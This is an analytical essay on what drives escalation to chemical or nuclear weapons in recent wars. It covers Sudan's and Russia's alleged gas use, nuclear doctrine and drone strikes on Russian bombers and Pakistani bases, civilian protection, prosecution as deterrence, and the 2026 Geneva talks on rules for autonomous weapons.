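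allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) describes a report by former OPCW officials who interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. They found credible evidence that people, including about 20 refinery workers with breathing problems, were exposed to toxic chemicals in 2024 and 2025, but they could not identify the substance or conclude that it came from a weapon.

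In September 2026, the Washington Post published documents that point to a stock of 290 chemical munitions. More than two dozen specialists and officials told the newspaper that the documents were credible. But Middle Eastern security officials had supplied them, and several governments in the region back a side in the war.

The OPCW has offered Sudan technical help to investigate the reports, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). Nobody has yet published results from an independent inspection of the sites. On present evidence, the army probably used chlorine at least once or twice, but it is much less certain how often it did so or when it stopped.

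According to the New York Times, the programme probably ended when American officials discovered it. The army began to win back the Khartoum area at about the same time, so either exposure or military success could explain why the programme ended. If the Post's figure is right, the army did not stop for lack of munitions, because it had far more than the two known attacks are likely to have used.

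### Tear gas and chloropicrin in Ukraine

The main agent used in Ukraine is CS, a tear gas that police use on rioters. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows this police use but forbids using tear gas as a method of warfare. Few people regard tear gas with the horror they feel for nerve agents, so calling it an atrocity weapon stretches the term. The more serious allegation concerns chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War that the convention bans in war under any circumstances.

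In May 2024 the OPCW considered Russia's and Ukraine's accusations against each other of using chemical weapons "insufficiently substantiated" (The Kyiv Independent, *Both Russian and Ukrainian chemical weapons claims insufficiently substantiated*). It later found CS, a tear gas, in material from the front line, first in a grenade and soil that Ukrainians had collected in a trench (OPCW, 2024). Two more reports followed in February and June 2025. None of the three reports named the side responsible, because Ukraine had asked for technical help and not for an investigation of blame.

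The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025) reports that Dutch and German intelligence services concluded that Russian troops use both tear gas and chloropicrin as standard practice, with the support of Russia's military leaders. Ukraine attributed at least three deaths directly to the chemicals. The Dutch ministry says that many more soldiers died from conventional weapons after gas forced them out of cover.

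In November 2026 a Ukrainian inquiry became the first to link a specific tear-gas attack to Russian troops, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The OPCW assisted the inquiry, which relied partly on a pro-Russian Telegram channel's video of the September 2024 attack.

Russia denies using chemical weapons. Its envoy to the OPCW said the inquiry rested on a fabricated post from a defunct channel, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*. Russian diplomats quoted by TASS had already argued that the OPCW's reports had no real basis and that technical assistance under the convention does not include interviewing witnesses or investigating. Russia also accuses Ukraine of using chloropicrin in the Donetsk region on 6 January and 17 April 2026, according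 to Aleshin (2026), in *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*. No independent body appears to have confirmed this. Russia's denial is hard to reconcile with a May 2023 report by a Kremlin-backed news channel, cited by Meduza, that Russian troops had used tear-gas grenades.

Russia's use of these agents does not follow defeats. Russia was advancing for most of 2024 and 2025. Ukraine counted more than 9,000 chemical attacks from February 2022 to July 2025, and a total of about 14,000 by November 2026. If both totals use the same definition, the rate rose from about 220 a month before the end of July 2025 to about 300 a month afterward.

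But drones may have given Russia a tactical reason to use gas. They have made open ground so dangerous that infantry on both sides shelter in dugouts, and gas can drive soldiers out of them and expose them to drones again. Tear gas could therefore be more useful to an army that is winning slowly and with heavy losses. Such an army is desperate only in Downes's broad sense. None of the published reports tests this explanation by comparing gas attacks on parts of the front with many drones to those on parts with few. The explanation also depends very little on AI.

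### Losing sides that did not use gas

Germany lost the Second World War without using its large stocks of the nerve agent tabun in battle, even when enemy armies were inside its borders and some Nazi leaders wanted to use it. Deterrence is the best explanation. By 1944, Allied bombers could reach any German city and could have retaliated with gas. German experts also wrongly believed that the Allies probably had nerve agents. Gas would also have been awkward for a retreating army that relied on horses and was fighting among its own civilians.

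The German leadership was murdering millions of people with gas in extermination camps, so moral revulsion at gas cannot have kept it from using gas in battle. The victims in the camps had no means of retaliating. Japan similarly used gas repeatedly in China, which could not reply in kind, but did not use it against American forces, even in 1945.

Iraq is the closest comparison, because the same government chose both to withhold chemical weapons and to use them within a few weeks. In January and February 1991 it did not use them against the American-led coalition driving it out of Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush had warned Saddam Hussein in a letter that using them would have terrible consequences for Iraq, which Iraqi officials later said they took as a nuclear threat. The coalition's troops also had protective equipment and moved too fast to make good targets. The coalition stopped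 well short of Baghdad, so Saddam's rule was not at stake in the same way as Kuwait, and he may have been saving the weapons for a last stand.

In March, Shia rebels rose against him in southern Iraq and threatened his rule much more directly. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, his forces used sarin against them. Desperation could explain the attack, but so could the fact that the rebels could not retaliate and no foreign army was coming to help them.

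Iran's case also counts against a simple link between losing and using gas. Iran suffered tens of thousands of casualties from Iraqi chemical weapons and was losing badly by 1988, yet no UN investigation confirmed that it used such weapons in return. Its leaders voiced religious objections, and it also had much less chemical weapons capacity than Iraq.

The other case is Syria in late 2024, when rebels with drones broke Assad's army and took Damascus in under two weeks. The government had already carried out more than 300 chemical attacks and was losing its conventional advantage completely, but no chemical attack from those days has come to light. The army may have collapsed too quickly for one, and too few soldiers may have been willing to carry out such an order. A sudden defeat by enemies with drones can evidently end a war before the stronger side has time to escalate.

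### Desperation and impunity

Desperation explains the start of chemical warfare better than its continuation. Iraq in 1983 and probably Sudan in 2024 turned to gas after conventional methods had failed. But Iraq in 1988 and Syria in 2016 used it while winning. By then, both had the weapons and experience using them, and had learned that they could withstand the punishment. A military failure may therefore have a lasting effect on how an army fights, as it may have had on Russia's army after Grozny.

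Whom governments gas depends on whether they expect to be punished for it. Iraq gassed Iranians, Kurds and Shia rebels, and Japan gassed Chinese troops, but neither gassed Americans. A government has more to gain from gas when conventional force is failing, but more to lose if the enemy can retaliate. Rebels whose drones have stopped an army would therefore be in most danger from gas if they have no powerful ally and cannot strike the capital.

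The taboo against chemical weapons helps discourage their use, though its effect is hard to separate from fear of retaliation. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argued that neither the cruelty of gas nor its limited usefulness fully explains why people condemn it more than other weapons, and that the stigma grew out of a particular political history. Denials by Syria, Sudan and Russia suggest that the stigma still matters, since a government that expected no consequences would have less reason to lie. But in Syria the stigma may also have shifted use towards agents that kill fewer people and attract less attention, which makes outside governments less likely to respond.

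These cases don't show how likely a losing government is to use gas. Almost every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and most governments that lose wars have no chemical weapons to use. Researchers also hear much more about attacks than about orders a leader considered but never gave.

### AI and access to chemical weapons

AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to obtain without giving anyone a new reason to use them. The governments of Iraq and Syria had such weapons without AI, so access was not the main constraint for states like these. Access matters more for armed groups such as the Islamic State, which wanted to do more than it could. Because physical obstacles would remain, Kempkey and colleagues call more severe terrorist attacks only a "realistic possibility", but they add that their estimates could be much too low, particularly for biological attacks.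 AI's help would make a group that already wants to kill large numbers of people more dangerous even if it had never lost a battle, so this danger comes from opportunity rather than from military failure.

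## Does the spread of precise conventional weapons make nuclear use more likely?

Several nuclear-armed governments say openly that they might use nuclear weapons first, whereas governments that use gas usually deny it. The nuclear-armed governments usually adopt this policy because they fear losing a conventional war, so the desperation mechanism is part of their official policy. Precise conventional weapons could therefore reduce the nuclear danger if the weaker nuclear state acquires them, or increase it if its enemy does.

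### Why weaker nuclear states threaten to go first

During the Cold War, NATO expected the Soviet Union and its allies to outnumber it in Europe. American war plans of the 1940s included atomic attacks to halt a Soviet advance. Once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return, it became hard to believe that the United States would start an all-out nuclear war over an invasion of Germany. In 1967 NATO adopted "flexible response", a strategy of fighting conventionally at first and using a few nuclear weapons if that failed. Supporters thought this smaller threat was easier to believe, but critics doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war small.

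Pakistan has a similar problem with India, whose economy and army are much larger. In *Posturing for Peace?* (2009), the political scientist Vipin Narang calls Pakistan's answer "asymmetric escalation", a threat to use nuclear weapons early against a conventional invasion. India's posture is "assured retaliation", a threat to respond with nuclear weapons only to attacks with weapons of mass destruction. When Indian officers began planning quick, shallow invasions, Pakistan developed a nuclear-capable missile with a range of only 60 kilometres to use against advancing troops. Narang argues that asymmetric escalation deters conventional attack well but is dangerous to maintain, because the weapons must be ready early in a crisis, when the risk of an accident or unauthorised use is greatest.

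Russia saw a stronger enemy's precision weapons as a reason to rely more on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, and Russia dropped the promise in 1993, partly because of precision weapons. After American guided bombs helped to defeat Iraq in 1991, Russia's General Staff modelled a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. In one scenario, the attacker destroyed a quarter of the strategic forces in Russia's Far East in three days. NATO's air war against Yugoslavia in 1999 made such an attack seem more plausible.

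### Did better conventional weapons make Russia rely less on the bomb?

If conventional weakness makes states rely on nuclear weapons, a state whose conventional forces grow stronger should rely on nuclear weapons less. Kristin Ven Bruusgaard, a political scientist, tested this by comparing Russia's weapons, exercises and official doctrine in 2000, in 2010, and from 2014 to 2020.

| Period | Precise long-range conventional missiles | When Russia might answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons | Major exercises |
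|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Almost none | In situations critical to national security | In 1999, forces practised a nuclear cruise missile attack |
| 2010 | Mostly still in development | When the state's very existence is under threat | In 2009, forces used nuclear-capable missiles, but officials did not advertise a nuclear strike |
| 2014–2020 | In service on aircraft, ships and land | When the state's very existence is under threat | In 2017, no reports of simulated nuclear strikes on Western targets |

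The pattern broadly supports the theory. *The Myth of Russia's Lowered Nuclear Threshold*, Ven Bruusgaard's shorter version of the argument in War on the Rocks, adds that Russian strategists wanted non-nuclear options to avoid an unhealthy dependence on nuclear ones. They doubted they could control a nuclear war once they had started it.

The timing fits less well. Russia tightened its conditions for nuclear use in 2010, when the short-range Iskander was its only new precision missile in service. Ven Bruusgaard argues that the doctrine reflected the forces Russia was planning to have, but a change in politics could also have led Russia to tighten the conditions. Russia still had about 2,000 shorter-range nuclear warheads in 2010, and most of its new missiles can carry either kind of warhead. Analysts at CNA, an American research organisation, argued in War on the Rocks that neither those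 who call Russia's low nuclear threshold a myth nor their opponents fully capture Russian thinking. Chatham House finds the evidence on how far conventional missiles replaced nuclear ones ambiguous.

The invasion of Ukraine then provided a test in the other direction, because it badly damaged Russia's conventional forces. BusinessLIVE's *Ukraine war drives shift in Russian nuclear thinking* (2024) reports the International Institute for Strategic Studies' finding that the war had reduced Russia's confidence in those forces and made shorter-range nuclear weapons more important to it. Ven Bruusgaard's theory would predict this, but the institute was mainly concerned with a future war against NATO, a much stronger opponent than Ukraine.

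### Russia in retreat, autumn 2022

Russia made its first nuclear threats of the war to keep other countries from intervening, not out of desperation. On 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, President Putin threatened anyone who interfered. He raised the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces three days later, when Russia still expected to win.

The best example of nuclear desperation on the stronger side is Russia in the autumn of 2022. After the rout near Kharkiv, its troops in Kherson were also in danger, because Ukraine's American guided rockets had damaged the bridges that supplied them. Cheap drones contributed to these setbacks, but AI had very little to do with them. Russia promised to use every available means to protect the provinces it was annexing. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (Desyatnikov, 2026) recounts that the director of the CIA later said there had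 been a "genuine risk" of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons. Bob Woodward's *War* (2024) reports that American intelligence put the chance at 50 per cent if Ukraine surrounded the Russian troops in Kherson. They were never surrounded, because Russia withdrew them across the river.

Podvig (2026), in *The limits of nuclear threats*, argues that Russia's own doctrine helped restrain it. At the time, the doctrine allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack only if the state's existence was at stake, and Russia could end the danger to itself by leaving Ukraine. China and India, whose goodwill Russia needed, also publicly opposed any nuclear use. This resembles the part of the condition for escalating that concerns what a state would lose, since nuclear use could have lost Russia its most important remaining partners. Nuclear use might also have gained Russia little, because Ukrainian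 troops were spread along a very long front.

Podvig concludes that nuclear weapons are essentially unusable and were not an effective means of coercion. The second claim is open to dispute, since Desyatnikov argues that nuclear threats did limit the military help that President Biden gave Ukraine. If so, the threats helped Russia and did it much less harm than a nuclear strike would have, so a government that would never use nuclear weapons could still have good reason to threaten to.

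### What the 2024 doctrine says about drones

Russia revised its nuclear deterrence policy on 19 November 2024. Paragraph 19(e) of the official English text, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), covers drones most directly. It makes nuclear use possible when Russia has reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off)" of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or other aerial weapons and on their crossing Russia's border. The equivalent condition in 2020 covered only ballistic missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*.

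Russia also loosened its general condition for answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. The attack previously had to threaten the state's "very existence", as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* explains. It now has to create a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. Russia also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both.

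Taken literally, the drone clause describes a condition that is very easy to meet. It gives no number for "massive", doesn't require the drones to carry nuclear weapons and sets no minimum level of damage. Russia's defence ministry has often reported shooting down more than a hundred Ukrainian drones in one night, so Ukraine has arguably met the condition many times.

But the clause permits nuclear use without requiring it, and leaves the decision to the president. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia only intimidates with nuclear weapons* judges that the decision almost certainly does not follow automatically from the published conditions. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish institute PISM, sees the revision as a reflection of weakened conventional forces and an attempt to frighten NATO, but not as a sign that nuclear use in Ukraine had become more likely.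 That reading is sensible, because Russia was gaining ground in November 2024 and its most immediate worry was that Western governments were letting Ukraine fire their missiles into Russia.

The clause has still given officials a basis for threats. On 23 November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's Security Council, wrote that massed attacks by non-nuclear aerial weapons effectively raise the question of a pre-emptive nuclear strike, according to Anadolu Agency's *Rusya*. He also claimed that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considers such a strike (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*). Medvedev has made many such threats and has little direct power. The week before, Russia had joined the United States and China in declaring that nobody can win a nuclear war. The Institute for the Study of War interprets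 Medvedev's article as an attempt to make Western governments stop Ukraine's drone and missile strikes.

Even a bluff of this kind counts as unconventional escalation, and cheap Ukrainian weapons helped provoke it. Vague threats are dangerous because they make it harder to tell a bluff from a warning. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) notes that Russian officials rarely define an existential danger, so anything from battlefield losses to greater Western involvement might qualify.

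### The strike on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used 117 small drones to attack the bases of Russia's long-range bombers. Its agents had smuggled the drones into Russia and launched them from lorries parked near the airfields, some of which were thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. AI was more important in this attack than in most drone attacks. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* reports that drones located and struck targets independently, using software trained to recognise Russian aircraft. Ukraine's security service described a mix of human control and autonomy, with some drones switching to AI after losing their signal.

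Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13. The defence analysts Jane's confirmed at least 22 as destroyed or heavily damaged, according to *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* (2025). The list CSIS compiled from images includes eight Tu-95s, the bombers that carry most of Russia's air-launched nuclear weapons.

CSIS considers that the strike met one of Russia's conditions for nuclear use, an attack on military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. This is debatable, because the damage to Russia's ability to retaliate was small. Russia had about 65 bombers assigned to nuclear missions, which accounted for 586 of its 2,832 strategic warheads. If those warheads were spread evenly among the bombers, the loss of eight aircraft would affect

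(8/65) × (586/2,832) ≈ 2.5 per cent

of the total. Russia could also give the warheads to other bombers, and most of its remaining ones are on submarines and land-based missiles.

Russia responded with conventional weapons. Putin told President Trump on 4 June that he would retaliate, and two nights later Russia fired hundreds of drones and missiles at Ukraine. Russia's defence ministry called this its response and said it had hit weapons factories, design bureaus and drone workshops, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia claims nighttime strikes on Ukraine were retaliation for Operation Spider's Web* (2025). President Zelensky described a massive attack on cities across almost the whole country, the Kyiv Independent reported. Prominent pro-war bloggers in Russia were disappointed that the attack was so routine, according to Meduza's *Not yet payback* (2025). American officials expected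 more to follow, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US says Russian retaliation for Operation Spider's Web yet to come* (2025), and Russia's long-range attacks increased sharply that month. CSIS found no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture.

*Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak 2025) offers a good explanation for this restraint. Russia had been using the bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, which made them ordinary military targets in practice, and they had almost never carried nuclear weapons on patrol since the 1960s. Starchak concludes that such attacks in a local conventional war will not provoke a nuclear response, but a single case cannot establish that. Starchak also warns that Ukraine could next attack submarines in port or land-based missiles, which matter far more to Russia's ability to retaliate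 than the bombers do.

Earlier incidents suggest that Russia's reaction depends heavily on who supplied the weapon. CSIS finds that Russia reacted quietly when Ukraine used its own drones against nuclear-capable bombers in 2023, but much more strongly when it suspected Western help. After Ukraine fired Western missiles into Russia in November 2024, Russia fired a new nuclear-capable missile at Ukraine. If this pattern holds, drones that a weaker state builds itself may carry less nuclear risk than missiles from a powerful ally, even when both hit the same target.

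### India and Pakistan, May 2025

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly Hindu tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India used guided missiles and bombs to attack what it called terrorist camps, including some in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft. The two countries then attacked each other with drones, in what was probably the first large drone battle between nuclear-armed states. People directed most of the weapons, though India's Israeli-made Harop drones can also home in on radar by themselves.

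On 10 May India struck air bases across Pakistan, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan attacked Indian bases, and its military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the authority that controls the nuclear arsenal. The defence minister then denied that a meeting was planned. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

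Pakistan's nuclear posture did not prevent the deepest Indian strikes since the 1971 war. It was designed mainly to stop an army from seizing territory, and precise weapons let India punish Pakistan without sending troops across the border. Each strike was less likely to provoke nuclear use than an invasion. But if governments come to see such strikes as safe, they may launch them more often, which could raise the total risk of nuclear use even as the risk from each strike falls.

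Pakistan also had less reason to be desperate because it could fight back conventionally. Its fighters, drones and missiles let its leaders claim a victory and stop. This partly supports the idea that giving the weaker side conventional weapons makes it rely less on nuclear ones. Pakistan announced a new conventional rocket force in August 2025, much as Russia had invested in conventional missiles after 2008. However, the fighting lasted only four days and outside governments pressed hard for a ceasefire, so nobody learned what Pakistan would do if it began to lose.

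### When conventional strikes endanger nuclear forces

All these cases concern a state that might choose nuclear escalation because it was losing. Escalation can also begin inadvertently, when conventional attacks threaten a state's nuclear forces and the state concludes that it must use them or lose them. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), Barry Posen warned that NATO might provoke the Soviet Union in this way during a conventional war. Cheap precise weapons could increase this danger even when neither side is close to defeat.

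In May 2024, Ukrainian drones struck radars that Russia uses to detect nuclear launches. A country that loses such a radar during a wider crisis may wonder whether the attacker is blinding it before a nuclear strike. India's bombing of Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase carried a similar risk, since Pakistan had to judge quickly whether the target was the airfield or the country's nuclear command. India denied rumours that it had also struck a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills.

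In older work on autonomy and nuclear stability, Horowitz and colleagues expected the states most afraid of losing their ability to retaliate to accept the riskiest kinds of automation. They also thought reliable automation could give leaders more time in a crisis, but they then considered machine learning too immature for high-risk nuclear tasks.

Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer examined newer conventional uses of AI in a 2025 study for SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. AI could make deliberate escalation more likely if it helps an attacker find mobile missiles or submarines. A state that doubts its nuclear weapons would survive an attack has a stronger reason to fire first, and an attacker that trusts its software may be more willing to strike those weapons. This matters most for smaller arsenals such as those of Pakistan, India and North Korea. Hidden submarines and dispersed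 missiles should keep large arsenals fairly safe in the near term. Russia's mild reaction to losing a few bombers may therefore be a poor guide to how Pakistan would react to a similar attack on its missiles.

AI could also contribute to inadvertent escalation by shaping what leaders believe. Decision-support software can summarise intelligence, predict an enemy's next move or recommend a response. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect such software to be better at sorting data than at judging intentions, and in a nuclear crisis the intention behind a strike may matter more than the damage it causes. Users may also accept the software's conclusions too readily, particularly when they have only minutes to decide. The danger is greatest for states such as Russia and the United States, which can launch on warning of an attack. A state that stores its warheads separately from its missiles has more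 time to discover a mistake.

Chernavskikh and Palayer also warn that AI malfunctions could lead to nuclear escalation. In March 2022, with no known involvement of AI, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. It might have responded differently if the missile had landed near Nur Khan on 10 May 2025.

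As Starchak notes, cheap drones also make it hard to identify the attacker if nobody claims responsibility. Ukraine claimed the June 2025 strike within hours. If small drones had emerged from lorries beside an Indian missile base during the fighting in May, India might well have blamed Pakistan's government, whoever had sent them.

### How much the absence of nuclear use can tell us

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the autumn of 2022, after the radar strikes of May 2024, or in either crisis of 2025. It is tempting to conclude that the danger was always negligible, but four crises are far too few to show that. If the chance of nuclear use in each crisis is *p*, and the crises are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them safely is

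(1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *n* = 4, the chance that every crisis ends without nuclear use is about 96 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent and 66 per cent if *p* is 10 per cent. Someone who began by thinking these two values of *p* equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of about 41 per cent after seeing all four crises end safely. Even if *p* were 50 per cent, all four would end safely one time in sixteen.

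It is harder still to tell whether drones have changed the risk. Suppose they doubled it from 1 to 2 per cent per crisis. There would have to be about 295 crises without nuclear use before that record was 20 times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one. The increase would still matter, because over 50 crises it would raise the chance of at least one nuclear attack from 39 to 64 per cent.

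No state has used nuclear weapons since 1945, but few cases in that period involved a nuclear state losing ground to an enemy with cheap, precise weapons, so governments' actions short of nuclear use are more informative. American officials said that in October 2022, when the Russian army was retreating, senior Russian officers discussed using tactical nuclear weapons. No comparable report emerged after drones destroyed Russian bombers in June 2025, when the front was holding. Two cases can't settle the matter, and the officials may have been wrong or have missed later discussions. But the cases suggest that a nuclear state may tolerate embarrassing losses to drones much more easily than the collapse of its army.

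## What would weaken the incentive to escalate?

Outsiders can do little about a losing commander's desperation, but they can change what the commander stands to gain by escalating. They can keep new weapons out of a war, protect the people a belligerent might attack, or punish whoever orders the attacks. Nearly all the evidence about these measures comes from ordinary weapons and piloted drones. AI is harder to keep out of a war because software is much harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. Governments have also begun to draft rules for weapons that choose their own targets.

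### Keeping drones out of wars

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, forbids members to export arms they know will be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or attacks on civilians. But Russia, Iran, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, which supply many of the drones in current civil wars, are not members. It is also debatable whether the treaty covers every kind of drone. Schwartz and colleagues want more explicit rules that all the major exporters accept, but expect the negotiations to be hard because so many drones have civilian uses.

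The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among 35 states, is strictest about missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. A Turkish TB2 carries about 150 kilograms and an FPV drone carries a few. China does not belong to the regime, so it can sell drones that the United States has agreed to restrict.

An embargo can achieve little when several governments want to arm the belligerents, as Sudan shows. The UN Security Council has had an arms embargo on Darfur since 2004, yet both sides have obtained drones from abroad. Schwartz and colleagues report that one Russian company sold drones to the RSF before changing sides in 2024. The embargo covers only Darfur, so deliveries to the army elsewhere in Sudan do not breach it. Drones also make interference more tempting for foreign governments, because they are cheap to give away and a government that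 flies its own risks no pilots.

China's export controls have had more effect, because Chinese factories make most of the world's small drones and their parts. The rise in farm-drone prices in Myanmar shows that a dominant supplier can make drones scarcer, but China restricted supply there to help the stronger side.

Rebels can get around controls by building their own drones. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the group that led the rebels into Damascus in 2024, had started making drones by 2019. Knowledge is even harder to control. Greenwood describes how Russian and Ukrainian drone builders have posted videos, technical advice and code on public social media for four years, and how experts with combat experience have begun working for other countries and armed groups.

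AI models that recognise vehicles or people are particularly hard to restrict. Developers have released many of them openly for uses such as traffic monitoring, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. An armed group would still need footage to adapt the model and a small computer to run it on. Governments can restrict the computers, but similar ones go into hobby robots and security cameras. Export controls can probably add some years to the time a group needs to acquire a large stock of good autonomous drones, but they are unlikely to keep a determined group from making a few poor ones.

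### Making attacks on civilians less useful

In the earlier example, shelling towns raised Varda's chance of victory from 0.40 to 0.55, a gain worth 15 to the government, against a loss of 10. Suppose that shelters, warning sirens and air defences halve that increase, so the chance rises only to 0.475. The gain is then worth 7.5, which is less than the loss, so the government has no reason to shell towns even though its army's position is as bad as before.

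This approach follows from Valentino and colleagues' explanation of mass killing in wars between states. They argue that belligerents kill civilians when they expect it to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production. If a population can keep living and working under attack, the attacker has less reason to expect either. The Syrian rebel commanders' account of their defeat suggests that protection can also affect who wins.

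Protection against drones has to change quickly to stay effective. Greenwood repeats a possibly apocryphal story about a Ukrainian factory that puts out a cookie whenever it launches a new drone and considers the design out of date once the cookie goes stale. Several times since 2022, new technology has made previously sound advice about avoiding drones dangerous. Fibre-optic drones are a likely example, since radio-signal detectors cannot pick them up.

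Some aid organisations give no advice because they fear getting it wrong. Greenwood thinks this is a mistake, because people in danger are asking for help, and wants specialists to monitor drone threats constantly. That seems right, provided the organisations can withdraw old advice as fast as they issue new advice.

Protecting civilians works less well against an attacker that wants them to leave, as Russia does around Kherson. Evacuating residents saves lives but gives Russia part of what it wants. Shelters and nets over the roads let some residents stay. Air defence is also scarce, so a government that uses interceptors to protect cities has fewer for its army.

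### Do law and punishment restrain belligerents?

Promising to obey the law does not seem to be enough to restrain governments. Valentino and colleagues found that signatories of the Hague and Geneva Conventions killed no fewer civilians than non-signatories, even among democracies and in wars where both sides had signed. But in the period they studied, governments that broke the conventions seldom faced prosecution unless they had lost. The finding is therefore good evidence against relying on signatures, but little evidence about whether a real risk of punishment would deter anyone.

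Stanton (2016) gives a more hopeful account of civil wars. It finds that many governments and rebel groups largely avoided attacking civilians, and attributes this to their need for support, since a belligerent that depends on voters, local communities or foreign governments loses more by killing civilians than one that does not. The study uses data on violence against civilians from 1989 to 2010 and case studies of conflicts in six countries, including El Salvador, Indonesia and Turkey.

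The two findings are compatible. A treaty has little force by itself, but it gives an audience a standard for judging a belligerent, which matters if the belligerent needs that audience. Chae's finding on the political damage from killing civilians at home supports this. In cases like Sudan, however, each side has a foreign backer that keeps supplying it whatever it does. One reviewer concludes from Stanton's book that investing in human rights and international law is among the best ways to stop massacres, but that is too optimistic for such cases.

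Research on prosecution also finds that deterrence depends on the belligerent. Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons concluded in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016) that the court can deter some governments and those rebels who seek legitimacy. It has been much less effective against belligerents that expect to stay out of its reach. In 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over attacks on Ukraine's power grid, and the attacks continued to grow.

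Prosecution can also come too late to deter. In October 2025 the court convicted Ali Kushayb, a militia leader, of crimes committed in Darfur more than twenty years earlier. Less than three weeks later, the RSF, which grew out of the same militias, captured El Fasher and massacred residents. These failures do not rule out deterrence, because there is no record of the attacks that commanders decided against for fear of prosecution.

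Quick exposure may deter escalation better than a trial in the distant future, and it may be one reason Sudan's army stopped its chlorine programme. Exposure depends on identifying the attacker, and drones make that harder, so fragments, serial numbers and flight records are worth collecting even when there is no prospect of a trial.

### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed at the UN in Geneva to start developing international rules on lethal autonomous weapons. The convention restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will draft the rules in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only after that whether to make them binding.

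According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. The conference's president said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

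The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026). The experts had already spent three years on a set of possible rules, which they adopted by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch judged these a sufficient basis for negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

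An earlier version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows what such rules might contain. Its ban on attacking civilians with autonomous weapons would add almost nothing, because the laws of war already forbid deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon. The draft also covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator carrying out any of those tasks, which excludes most of the attacks that matter to the three-link argument.

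| Use of a weapon | Would the draft cover it? |
|---|---|
| A pilot chases a cyclist with an FPV drone | No, the pilot selects the target |
| Software guides a drone into a bus that the pilot has picked | No, for the same reason |
| A Shahed flies to the coordinates of a power station | Probably not, since people chose the target before launch |
| Software suggests targets, and officers approve and bomb them | No, people carry out the attack |
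| A loitering munition searches for radars and attacks one by itself | Yes |
| A swarm picks its own victims in a crowd | Yes |

The draft might still slow the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups, because states would have to refrain from making or transferring any that nobody can use lawfully. States would also have to limit where and for how long the weapons operate, and make it possible to switch them off. Under the draft, people remain responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. A version from the summer of 2026 also required the weapons' behaviour to be traceable and explainable. Together, these provisions would make it harder for a commander to blame a massacre on faulty software.

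The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommended two additions to that summer version. One would ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger. The other would restore a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This rule would exclude a bus that carries soldiers in the morning but may be full of civilians by the time the weapon detects it.

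A ban on weapons that target people could do more to prevent deliberate attacks on civilians than a clause forbidding those attacks, because investigators would not have to prove what a commander intended. Using the weapon would be a violation even if the victims were soldiers, as it is with poison gas. Such a ban would be hard to verify, though, because a drone that recognises tanks may need only new software to recognise people.

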